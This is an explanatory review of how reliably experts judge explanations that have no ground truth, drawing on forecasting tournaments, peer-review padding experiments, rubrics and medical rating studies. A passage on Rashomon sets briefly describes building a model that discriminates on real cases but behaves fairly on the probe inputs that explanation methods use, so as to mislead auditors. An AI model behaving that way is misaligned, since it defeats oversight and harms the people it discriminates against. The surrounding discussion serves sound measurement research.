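# Evaluating explanations without ground truth: expert judgement and feedback to evaluators

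## Why explanations rarely come with a correct answer

Evaluating an explanation means judging how good it is, such as whether the reasons behind a forecast are sound, whether an account of an AI model's behaviour is right, or whether the argument in a research proposal holds up. People do this often. Intelligence analysts attach memos to their estimates, investment committees read a written thesis before they commit money, and managers weigh rival arguments about whether a project is feasible. Readers usually have no correct answer to check these texts against, so they rely on expert judgement, their own or someone else's. Research on how reliable that judgement is, and on whether feedback can improve it, comes mainly from forecasting, the psychology of judgement and machine learning.

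*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a forecast that shows the difficulty. It comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The question was whether the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster put the chance at 2% and gave two reasons: time was running out, and the United States still insisted on discussing nuclear weapons, which Kim Jong Un had shown no sign of accepting.

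A second forecaster might also answer 2% but argue from precedent. The six governments have not held a round of talks since 2008, and diplomacy that has stalled for five years seldom restarts in any given fortnight. Real forecasters reason like this. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, quote a user of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open who saw a 5% chance that Kim would visit Seoul before October 2019, because no North Korean leader had been there since the Korean War.

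The talks did not resume. Forecasting researchers commonly score a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Both forecasters score (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004, which is nearly perfect. Had the talks resumed, both would have scored (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, nearly the worst score possible. Their scores are equal either way because the formula doesn't use their explanations, so nothing that happened in that fortnight could have shown which forecaster reasoned better.

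Outcomes are a weak guide even when the probabilities differ. Suppose a careful forecaster says 10%, which is exactly right given everything anyone could know, and a careless one says 30%. Nine times in ten the event does not happen, and the careful forecaster has the lower squared error, 0.01 against 0.09. When the event does happen, the careless forecaster has the lower error, 0.49 against 0.81. Over many such questions the careful forecaster does better, averaging 0.09 against 0.13, which is why tournaments rank people over a whole season. But a season's average measures the forecaster and is only indirect evidence about any one rationale, since a good forecaster can justify an accurate probability with poor reasoning.

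### The basic terms

An explanation states why something happened, why a system behaved as it did, or why a judgement should be believed. The author is the person or AI system that produces it. The evaluator is the person or AI system that judges its quality, and evaluators who rate the same explanations form a panel. Ground truth is an independent record of the correct answer that anyone can use to check a judgement. Whether the talks resumed is the ground truth for the 2% forecast, but there is none for the rationale, which is the forecaster's written explanation for the 2%.

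Forecast rationales are easier to evaluate than many other explanations, because at least the number beside the text can eventually be checked against what happened. Accounts of an AI model's behaviour come with no such number. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to say why a model produced a given output, often work with feature importances, a list that gives each input to the model a positive or negative number for its contribution to one prediction. Knowing whether the prediction was right does not show whether the list is right. Arguments in research and policy are even harder to evaluate. Grant applicants argue that a method will work, or a ministry argues that a new rule will cut accidents, and the conclusion may be too vague or too far in the future to score at all.

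### Why ground truth is missing

The process behind a model's behaviour is often hidden. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on measuring the quality of AI explanations, that ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what people want the explanation to supply. Their example is an image model that labels a picture as a bird, and an explanation method that produces a heatmap meant to show which regions drove the decision. If the heatmap highlights an odd part of the picture, either the model relied on that part and is flawed, or it relied on the bird and the heatmap is wrong. A heatmap that looks right is just as ambiguous, because a flawed model and a flawed explanation method can together produce one. The model and the explanation can each be sound or flawed, and a reader who judges by appearance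 reaches the correct conclusion in only one of the four combinations, where both are sound.

A model's predictions are not enough to establish whether an explanation of it is correct, because models can make similar predictions by different internal means. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of such models, called Rashomon sets. One model in a set may use a protected attribute such as race while another ignores it. An explanation that is true of one is then false of the other, even though their predictions on the available data look the same. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that many explanation methods use to probe it.

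Human authors also obscure their reasoning, mostly unintentionally. Karvetski and colleagues note that forecasters leave out reasoning that is tacit, hard to put into words or too long to type, and that they sometimes add justifications afterwards that played no part in the forecast.

A second difficulty is that several different explanations can all be correct. The six-party talks failed to resume both because a fortnight is short and because the parties disagreed about the agenda. The same thing happens with numerical explanations in explainable AI. Rawal and colleagues applied four widely used explanation methods to a neural network's classification of one patient as diabetic. The method they label "Gradients" ranked family history of diabetes highest. SHAP ranked glucose highest and counted the patient's body mass index (BMI) as evidence against diabetes. LIME counted BMI as evidence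 for diabetes and insulin as evidence against it. Integrated Gradients also counted BMI as evidence for diabetes, but counted blood pressure as evidence against it.

Some of these lists may be wrong about the network, and Rawal and colleagues, who regard them as contradictory, propose a test to sort good from bad. But the lists can also disagree partly because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures how the output would change if an input changed slightly, whereas SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and an average one among the inputs. For a patient slimmer than average, BMI can lower the prediction compared with the average patient even though gaining weight would raise it. SHAP then gives BMI a negative sign and the gradient gives it a positive one, and both are correct. There is no single correct importance for BMI until researchers agree on what "importance"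 means, and they have not agreed. In *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) find no consensus even on what counts as an explanation, and no formal gold standard for feature-based explanations.

Some outcomes take years to arrive, and others are never observed. The questions in the IARPA tournament stayed open for only weeks or months, but it may take ten years to find out whether the case for a research programme was right. A funder who turns a proposal down never learns what the project would have found, and a government that adopts a safety rule never observes what would have happened without it. Results also depend partly on luck, as with the 10% and 30% forecasts above. Amstat News (2026), a magazine for statisticians, notes that in clinical research a well-designed trial can appear to fail because the sample was small,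 while a weaker analysis appears to succeed through chance or bias. A funder who judged the two research plans by those results would reward the worse one.

Finally, an explanation's quality depends on its reader and purpose. When a self-driving car brakes, an engineer needs an explanation detailed enough to find a fault, while the driver needs to know quickly whether to take the wheel. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that human ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. Better instruments may one day reveal what a network computes, and some outcomes become known with time, but neither would produce a single correct grade for an explanation that serves the engineer well and the driver badly.

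### Properties in place of truth

The self-driving example comes from Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, an early survey of the problem. They reasoned that a common benchmark of correct answers rarely exists because explanations are subjective and their uses vary so much. They proposed examining an explanation's properties instead: generalizability, or how far its knowledge carries over to other cases; fidelity, or how closely it matches the system; and persuasibility, or how well users understand and respond to it. They also warned against taking users' satisfaction as the sole standard, which is important here because satisfaction is the easiest of these things to collect.

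Evaluating explanations by their properties became the normal approach. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter in an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, presents this approach as a response to the lack of ground truth for explanations. Researchers have since added more properties, and the vocabulary has changed. Most now speak of faithfulness and plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the system's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is correct. Evaluators also have to consider usefulness, which is whether the explanation helps a particular person do a particular task, such as finding a bug, contesting a decision or judging when to distrust the model.

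An explanation can have any one of these without the others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component makes a decision and a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, explains it. Because the generator has learned what human explanations sound like, its output can be highly plausible without any connection to how the decision was made. Conversely, the odd heatmap from a flawed bird classifier is faithful but looks like a mistake.

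Moshkovitz and colleagues give examples of explanations that are not useful. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have altered the model's decision. An applicant who is told that their loan would have been approved had they been ten years younger may learn something true about the model but have nothing to act on. A heatmap may correctly mark a lesion on a mammogram that the radiologist had already found, and add nothing about risk, diagnosis or what to do next. That explanation is plausible and may well be faithful too. An explanation can also be useful despite being somewhat less faithful. A short summary of a model's behaviour leaves out detail and is often easier to work with for that reason. Whether the loss of faithfulness is acceptable depends on the task.

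Moshkovitz and colleagues also show how little of this has reached practice. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. The model classed 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, about 11% as formally defining what explainability requires, and 11% as including a study with users. They checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of those, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too large for that to matter much.

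Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of these methods is small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to reply. Of the 34, 15 (44.1%) named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a challenge, and eight said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Three quarters nevertheless reported that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which 15 people did; only four had run a user study. Comparison with expert knowledge is sensible when there are few other options, but it mostly measures plausibility. If the model has learned something false, a faithful explanation will disagree with the expert and be judged worse for it.

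### Reliability and validity

Expert ratings can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistent the ratings are when the same person, or someone else, rates the same thing again. Validity is how closely the ratings track the quality the organisers want to measure.

Suppose two evaluators read three rationales, of 20, 80 and 200 words. Both score them 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, and both give the same scores again a month later. Their scores are perfectly reliable, but their validity is very poor if both evaluators were rewarding length and the 20-word rationale had the soundest reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues found that human raters in the tournament did favour longer rationales, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a single forecast. The raters also agreed with one another only modestly.

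Poor reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, the standard mathematics of measurement by tests, the correlation between a rating and the quality it is meant to measure cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. An evaluator whose repeated ratings correlate at 0.25 can therefore reach a validity of at most 0.5. Low validity does not limit reliability in this way, as the two evaluators who love long rationales show. A second set of ratings is enough to estimate reliability, but estimating validity requires information from outside the ratings.

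### The feedback loop and the step that breaks

Professional forecasters can improve because they learn how their forecasts compare with what happened. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier formula gives a score of 0.0004. The forecaster receives this score and can then adjust.

An evaluator of explanations could in principle learn the same way. The evaluator rates a rationale 4 out of 5, and someone scores that rating against a standard and gives the evaluator the score. Feedback can take different forms. Outcome feedback describes what turned out to be true ("the talks did not resume"). Performance feedback measures how well the evaluator has judged, usually as a score. Cognitive feedback shows which features the evaluator's ratings depend on and which predict success, for instance that the evaluator gives extra points for length although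 length predicts nothing.

Without ground truth, there is no correct answer to compare with an evaluator's rating of 4. This problem is easy to overlook because an organiser can use almost any standard instead and still compute a score to two decimal places and send it out. If the standard is the average rating of a panel that likes long rationales, an evaluator who takes the feedback seriously will learn to like them too.

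Researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing correct answer. The first is the ratings themselves. An organiser can check whether evaluators repeat their own ratings and how far a panel agrees. The second is other evaluators' reports, which are compared with an evaluator's own report to give a peer score. The third is the known-answer case, a test item whose correct evaluation the organisers know but the evaluator does not.

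Explanations rarely come with a correct answer, but researchers can construct cases that do. *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* (2020) describes how to generate artificial data from equations that the researchers choose, so that they know in advance what a correct explanation must contain. It then uses three such data sets to test LIME. The artificial data cannot settle whether success on these cases carries over to a real patient's diagnosis or to a forecaster's reasons for saying 2%.

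## How experts rate explanations and what their ratings reward

The tournament that produced the 2% forecast on North Korea also collected expert ratings of rationales. Because the outcomes later became known, researchers could check whether highly rated rationales came with accurate forecasts, which they usually can't do.

The ratings date from the tournament's fourth and last season. The organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a second platform, who scored each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5 and could then revise their own forecasts. These raters were unusually well prepared, because they had already forecast on the same questions and had a checklist of good forecasting practice to use. They did not see the probability that went with each rationale, so they had to judge the text. Karvetski and colleagues left out very short rationales, rationales with fewer than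 three ratings, and questions with more than two possible answers. That left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, or about 11 ratings each. The rationales averaged 133 words, more than twice the average in the researchers' main sample.

### How far two raters agree

Percentage agreement, the obvious way to compare two raters, can make them seem more consistent than they are. Suppose two people sort 100 explanations into good and bad. Both call the same 50 good and the same 20 bad, so they agree on 70% of the explanations. They disagree on the other 30, with each rater calling a different 15 good.

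Some of that agreement would have happened if neither had read a word. Each rater calls 65 of the 100 good. Two people who gave out "good" at random at that rate would both say good 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of the time and both say bad 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the time, so they would agree on 54.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

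κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

In the tournament, 850 pairs of raters rated at least 100 of the same rationales, and their average kappa was .24. Basic kappa is a strict measure on a five-point scale because it treats a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Correlation counts near misses as partial agreement, and the average correlation between two raters was .33. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories, 3 or below and above 3, the raters agreed on 68.6% of rationales, but kappa fell to .12, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64%.

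These figures are low, but agreement is little higher for other expert judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5 found a kappa of .28 for diagnoses of major depression.

Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, when almost everything falls into one category. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), expert reviewers checked AI-written answers for invented content and gave the same verdict on 74% of them, but kappa was negative. For example, suppose two raters both pass 74 answers out of 100 and disagree on the other 26, with each passing 13 that the other fails. Each rater then passes 87, so chance agreement is 77.4%, higher than the 74% they achieved, and kappa is −.15. The raters may have good judgement but have seen too few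 bad answers to show it. Reports of kappa should therefore include the raw agreement and the share of items in each category.

Researchers sometimes use this problem to explain away poor agreement, but readers can check such explanations with simple arithmetic. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people of differing expertise rated explanations of two neural networks on five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the explanations themselves, was about .06. The paper attributes this to experts being stricter than beginners, by 0.4 to 0.6 points, and stresses that 76% to 78% of ratings were within one point of each other. But for one of the networks, the average scores were close to 4. Two raters who ignored the explanations and gave 3, 4 and 5 at random, with 4 twice as likely as either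 of the others, would be within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. A half-point difference in strictness also cannot account for the 22% to 24% of comparisons in which ratings were at least two points apart.

### What averaging repairs

An organiser can reduce inconsistency by averaging several raters, since their individual quirks partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the reliability R of the average of k raters when any two of them correlate at r:

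R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the tournament's correlation of .33 between two raters, the average of three raters has a reliability of .60, and the average of ten has a reliability of .83 (3.3 / 3.97). A second panel of ten from the same pool would therefore produce averages that correlate at about .83 with the first panel's, which is respectable given how little any two raters agree.

Adding raters helps less when their ratings correlate very weakly. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected about 24 sets of ratings for each explanation, and the averages were still only modestly reliable. By the formula, the average of 24 raters whose ratings correlate at .05 has a reliability of .56.

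More seriously, averaging does not remove errors that raters share. Each rating has a part common to all raters and a part specific to one rater. At a correlation of .33, the common part makes up 33% of the variance and the individual part 67%. Averaging ten raters cuts the individual part to a tenth, 6.7, but leaves the common part at 33, so the reliability is 33 / 39.7 = .83. If half of the common part were a liking for long texts that has nothing to do with quality, the reliability would still be .83, and no one could detect the bias from the ratings alone. But the average would correlate with quality at only √(16.5 / 39.7) = .64, and an infinitely large panel would raise that only to √(16.5 / 33) = .71.

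### High ratings and accurate forecasts

Karvetski and colleagues measured a forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with the crowd's. The crowd's forecast was the median of the 11 forecasts other people had made just before it. If the crowd said 20% and the forecaster 2%, and the event did not happen, the forecaster beat the crowd by 0.04 − 0.0004 = 0.0396. This comparison adjusts for some questions being easier than others.

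Average ratings correlated with this measure at .07, which when squared means that the two shared about half of one per cent of their variation. The ratings were slightly informative at the bottom of the scale. When the researchers sorted rationales into nine equal groups by rating, average accuracy rose from −0.10 in the lowest group to −0.05 in the third. In the middle and top thirds, higher ratings brought no detectable gain in accuracy. The ratings could therefore have helped a reader avoid the worst rationales, but not choose between a decent one and an excellent one.

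Neither inconsistency among the raters nor luck in the outcomes fully explains such a low correlation. Each rationale received about 11 ratings, so their average should have a reliability of around .84, and correcting for the remaining noise raises the correlation from .07 to only .08. Luck does weaken any correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast, but another measure correlated with accuracy at .23 on the same forecasts. That measure uses Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), sixty reasoning patterns that a language model scores in each rationale and that the researchers combine into one quality score.

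Ratings were much better at identifying good forecasters. Among 141 people with at least ten rated rationales, average rating correlated with accuracy over the season at .40. The EQM score correlated at .50, but with so few people the difference could be chance (p = .097). The difference was clearer among everyone with at least five rated rationales (.48 against .36, p = .028). A correlation of .40 is useful, so an organiser who has no track record for a candidate could reasonably ask experienced colleagues to rate ten of the candidate's rationales.

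Part of the gap between .07 and .40 arises because luck averages out over many forecasts. Length may explain another part. In the main tournament sample, people who habitually wrote longer rationales were somewhat better forecasters (a correlation of .24), perhaps because they were more diligent. But the length of a single rationale hardly predicted the accuracy of its forecast. A rater who rewards length would therefore pick out some good forecasters but learn almost nothing about which of their rationales were sound.

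### What the raters rewarded

The raters rewarded length. The square root of a rationale's word count, which gives each extra word less weight as the text grows, correlated at .62 with its average rating and at −.03 with the accuracy of the same forecasts. Only one of the sixty reasoning patterns, "Fact Based", correlated more strongly with the ratings, at .64.

The raters could mostly tell good features of an explanation from bad ones. They tended to give high marks to concrete reasoning and attention to timing, which went with accuracy, and low marks to gut feeling, oversimplification and confirmation bias, which went with error. Karvetski and colleagues listed each feature's correlation with ratings and its correlation with accuracy, then checked whether features that ranked high on one list also ranked high on the other. The two lists correlated at .45.

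The raters were much worse at knowing how much each feature mattered. Simple correlations can hide this because the features overlap. For example, a rationale full of facts is usually also long. The researchers therefore fitted two regressions, one predicting the rating and the other predicting accuracy, to estimate each feature's contribution while holding the others constant. Both used 50 reasoning patterns and the square root of word count as predictors. The researchers then divided each coefficient by the total size of all the coefficients in its regression, so that they could compare the share of weight raters gave a feature with the share it deserved as a guide to accuracy.

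Length had the largest weight in the regression for ratings and a small negative weight in the regression for accuracy. "Extreme Confidence", which means stating flatly that something will or will not happen, had a weight close to zero in the regression for ratings but the largest weight in the one for accuracy, where it predicted lower accuracy. Overlooking this pattern matters because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who says 2% instead of 15% improves their score by about 0.02 if the event does not happen and worsens it by about 0.24 if it does. Across all the features, the two sets of weights correlated at .06.

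That last figure probably makes the raters look worse than they were. Accuracy is noisy, so the regression predicting it estimates its weights imprecisely, and imprecision alone pulls a correlation between two sets of weights towards zero. The finding about length does not depend on the regressions, because it is clear from the simple correlations (.62 against −.03).

The organisers had asked for usefulness, not accuracy, and a long rationale with many sources could help its reader even if its author drew the wrong conclusion from them. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) had already tested whether highly rated tips from the same system helped readers, who could change their forecasts after reading a tip. Average ratings correlated at .45 with how often readers changed their forecasts, but at .01 with whether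 the changes improved accuracy.

Many of the tips had prompted only one change of forecast, so the measure of improvement is rough and could hide a weak relation. Still, improvement was partly predictable. On 500 tips that had each prompted more than three changes, a statistical model of the wording predicted improvement at .21, compared with .02 for length. The clues in the wording were modest. Allowing for length, quotation marks, numbers and parentheses went with high ratings, while adverbs and conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas" went with tips that helped. Such conjunctions often introduce a qualification, which is consistent with the later finding about extreme confidence.

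### Padding on purpose

Correlations like these don't show whether the raters were responding to length itself, because long rationales may also be better in ways that nobody measured. Researchers can test this by lengthening a text without improving it and seeing whether its rating changes.

*Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) tested how a review's length affects its ratings at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. A peer review explains why a paper deserves to be accepted or rejected, and conferences and funders increasingly want to know which reviews are good. The researchers chose ten reviews and padded each by hand, repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions as sentences. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned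 458 experienced reviewers to judge either the original or the padded version of one review, without telling them that the study was about length.

Goldberg and colleagues found that the padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. A random rating of a padded review was higher than a random rating of its original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The evaluators also rated four qualities on a five-point scale, and padding raised the ratings for all of them. Coverage rose most, by 0.83 points. Evaluators also thought that the padded reviews gave better evidence for their claims (by 0.31) and showed a better understanding of the paper (by 0.25), although the padding contained no new evidence or thought. Padding raised the scores given by senior reviewers, who normally supervise others, by 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers.

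These evaluators had not reviewed the papers, and their scores had no consequences. People who know a paper well, or who have a prize to award, might notice the repetition. But the experiment shows that length alone can raise qualified readers' ratings, which the tournament data could only suggest.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer AI-written explanations also made readers more confident that a language model's answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The questions had known answers, so it was possible to confirm that the extra confidence was misplaced.

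Evaluators also respond to things outside the text. Goldberg and colleagues compared NeurIPS reviews of similar length that outsiders had rated about equally, and found that authors rated reviews recommending acceptance of their paper 1.41 points higher than reviews recommending rejection. Reputation can have a similar effect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) told some of their 162 participants that an AI model was more advanced than it was, and others that it was less advanced. The resulting difference in opinion shrank as participants used the model but did not disappear. The tournament organisers guarded against such influences by hiding the author and the forecast from raters, though an explanation's length is harder to hide.

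### A more favourable result

The tournament ratings were poor guides to the accuracy of single forecasts, but a later and larger set of ratings was better. It comes from *Team Dynamics*, an experiment on group forecasting whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Participants gave a range of values instead of a probability, and later rated other people's rationales by how much each one helped them update their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 42,809 rationales with at least three ratings each. A rationale's average helpfulness rating correlated with the accuracy of its forecast at .19, compared with .07 in the tournament, and this time the human ratings predicted accuracy better than the EQM score did.

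| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | EQM score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tournament, single forecasts | .07 | .23 |
| Earlier tournament, forecasters | .40 | .50 |
| *Team Dynamics*, single forecasts | .19 | .16 |
| *Team Dynamics*, forecasters | .33 | .46 |

The human advantage on single forecasts is small, but with so many rationales it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratings were also informative over their whole range, with accuracy still rising through the middle and top thirds, where it had levelled off in the tournament. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EQM score, because the researchers had fitted it to the old tournament and did not adjust it, while the human raters were judging the current questions. Even so, these data rule out any general claim that people cannot recognise a good rationale.

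It is hard to say why the raters did better, because the questions, the forecasters, the form of the forecasts, the measure of accuracy and the instructions to raters had all changed together. The instructions are one plausible reason. "Did this help you update?" is a more concrete question than how well a text fits a checklist, and raters can answer it by noticing how the text changed their own forecast. But this is a guess, and the tips that changed readers' minds in the earlier tournament did not make those readers more accurate. The raters also still preferred longer texts. The square root of word count correlated with helpfulness at .53 and was again one of the best predictors of a rating. So a shared preference for long texts does not make ratings worthless, and how much harm it does depends on what else the raters notice and whether longer texts are better in that setting.

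### Rubrics

The average kappa was only .24 even though the tournament's raters had a rubric, the usual remedy for inconsistent rating. This written list of criteria, called CHAMPS KNOW, had ten items, including comparison with similar past cases, the use of mathematical models, other people's perspectives and "wildcards", meaning unlikely events that could upset a forecast. Its designers had refined it over four seasons, and forecasters had learned it in training.

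The form of the rubric may have contributed to the problem. Raters gave one overall score for all ten checklist items, from 1 (no use of the checklist) to 5 (great integration of it), so each rater had to decide how to weigh a missing comparison class against a good wildcard. A checklist may also encourage the preference for length, since a rationale that mentions eight items will usually be longer than one that makes a single decisive point.

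A more structured alternative is to replace the overall score with a series of yes-or-no questions. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents such a rubric, called Rubrik, and CUBE, a collection of about 26,000 explanations by people and six language models. The people and models answered multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading, and explained their choices.

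An evaluator first checks whether the explanation states an action and a reason for it, such as "the right answer is D because...". If so, it counts at least as a "commentary". The evaluator then checks its grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. If it fails on any of these, it is a bad commentary and the evaluation stops. If it passes them all, the evaluator checks whether it also offers evidence, which would make it a "justification", and whether that evidence is plausible. In the last stage, the evaluator checks whether it is an "argument", which adds emotional appeals or qualifiers meant to persuade, and whether the author's stance is clear.

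Galvan-Sosa and colleagues had two experts apply the rubric to 920 explanations, and report agreement of .86 on the type of explanation and .878 on the detailed criteria. These figures cannot be compared with the much lower .24, partly because they come from a measure that the researchers devised for nested categories. Most of the explanations were also justifications, and few were bad. Raw agreement is easy to achieve when most items belong to one category, as the arithmetic of kappa shows.

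About 97% of the bad commentaries from open language models, and 99% of those from closed ones, failed because they were not concise. Human authors failed more often on coherence. So a rubric can reverse evaluators' usual bias toward length, because they will mark padding down if a question makes them look for it.

That does not make them better judges of reasoning. Under the rubric's stopping rule, an explanation with excellent evidence and one redundant sentence can fail at the first stage, before the evaluator considers the evidence. An explanation of a wrong answer can pass every test. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric does not directly assess the quality of reasoning and that a poor explanation may reflect poor communication. They also left out fidelity to the system being explained because they considered it too specific to AI. The rubric therefore mostly tests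 how well an explanation is written and how plausible it seems.

Raters may also fail to judge each quality separately. In the study of counterfactual explanations, people rated five qualities, and a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in their ratings. They seem to have formed one overall impression and based all five ratings on it. Experts may do the same, since they gave padded peer reviews higher scores on every criterion, including those that padding could not have affected.

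Medicine provides the largest test of whether detailed criteria make experts agree. HealthBench is a data set in which physicians judge whether AI-written answers to health questions meet each criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they passed 77% of the items overall and most cases had two judges, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly .36, close to the kappa in the invented example of the 100 explanations.

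The researchers then looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few severe physicians were not the cause. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether an answer passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. Most of the disagreement was specific to particular cases, especially borderline ones, and no feature the researchers tried predicted it well. Rewriting the criteria would therefore have removed little of it. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the health question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This explained only about 3% of the variation, but it suggests that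 organisers should give evaluators fuller cases before they give them longer rubrics.

Experts can agree closely when a rubric's criteria are specific enough. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians used detailed rubrics to grade the steps of a model's clinical reasoning. The study compared each physician's grades with a reference verdict based on the other two, with a fourth settling their disagreements, and the average kappa was .81. Agreement was lowest on whether the model had applied the evidence properly, where individual physicians' kappas ranged from .48 to .69. The estimates for the evidence stages are imprecise because few answers met those criteria. But the pattern makes sense, because deciding whether a finding supports a conclusion takes clinical judgement that a more detailed rubric does not supply, while a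 physician can check whether an answer contains the finding just by reading it.

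## What ratings alone can tell an evaluator

The tournament researchers knew how the forecasts had turned out, so they could tell that raters gave too much credit for length. Most organisers have only the ratings that each evaluator gave each explanation. From these they can still work out how consistent and how severe each evaluator is, how much of the scale each one uses, how far each agrees with the panel, and which visible features of the explanations the ratings correlate with. They can give evaluators any of this as feedback, but some of it is much safer to act on than the rest.

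### Consistency with oneself

An organiser can give an evaluator some explanations twice, far enough apart that the evaluator has forgotten the first rating, and then correlate the two sets of ratings. If this test-retest correlation is low, the organiser can tell the evaluator, without any outside standard, that they gave the same text different scores and that the scores cannot both be right. Under classical test theory, the validity of the ratings also cannot exceed the square root of this correlation.

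A high correlation between an evaluator's first and second ratings doesn't mean the ratings stayed the same. If an evaluator rates three explanations 5, 3 and 1 and later rates them 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1, although two of the ratings have changed. Counting how many scores stay the same has a different flaw, because an evaluator who gives nearly everything a 3 will rarely change a score but is little help to anyone choosing between explanations.

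The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio deals with both problems. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) explains that the ratio is named after David Weiss and James Shanteau, who created it, and the statistician William Cochran, who had already proposed a similar ratio for another purpose.

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much an evaluator's ratings vary between different explanations, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the evaluator rates the same explanation again. Researchers usually measure both with mean squares from an analysis of variance, which are averages of squared differences.

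For the evaluator above, the three explanations average 4.5, 3 and 1.5. The squared distances of these averages from the overall average of 3 add up to 4.5. Multiplying by the two ratings per explanation and dividing by 2, one less than the number of explanations, gives a discrimination of 4.5. The ratings of the first and third explanations are each 0.5 away from that explanation's average, and both ratings of the second equal its average, so the six squared distances add up to 1. Dividing by the three repeated pairs gives an inconsistency of 0.33, so the ratio is 13.5. A second evaluator who gives 3, 3, 3 and then 3, 3, 4 repeats more scores exactly but has a ratio of only 1, because this evaluator's scores differ no more between explanations than between two readings of the same one.

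*Criteria for performance evaluation* tests the CWS ratio on tasks that do have correct answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at targets. Their rankings by CWS, which ignores the correct answers, correlated with their rankings by accuracy at about .46 for the students and .68 for the golfers. The samples are small, but the ratio did reflect some skill.

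A useless evaluator can also get a high ratio. Someone who scores explanations by counting their words will always separate long ones from short ones and will give the same explanation the same score every time, so their inconsistency is zero and their ratio is infinite. A low ratio is therefore good reason to tell an evaluator that something is wrong, but a high ratio is not enough reason to tell them that their judgement is sound.

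### Severity and use of the scale

An evaluator's average rating is a poor measure of severity when evaluators have read different explanations. Thomas Eckes's chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) shows this with an examination in German as a foreign language, in which 18 trained evaluators rated essays by 307 people on a scale from 2 to 5. Two evaluators had almost the same average, 3.45 and 3.48. After Eckes adjusted for the essays each had read, their averages were 3.15 and 3.94, because the first was a severe evaluator with strong essays and the second was a lenient evaluator with weak ones.

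The adjustment comes from the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the texts and the severity of the evaluators together. It considers the odds that an evaluator will give a score of k instead of the score just below it:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − β − α − τ_k

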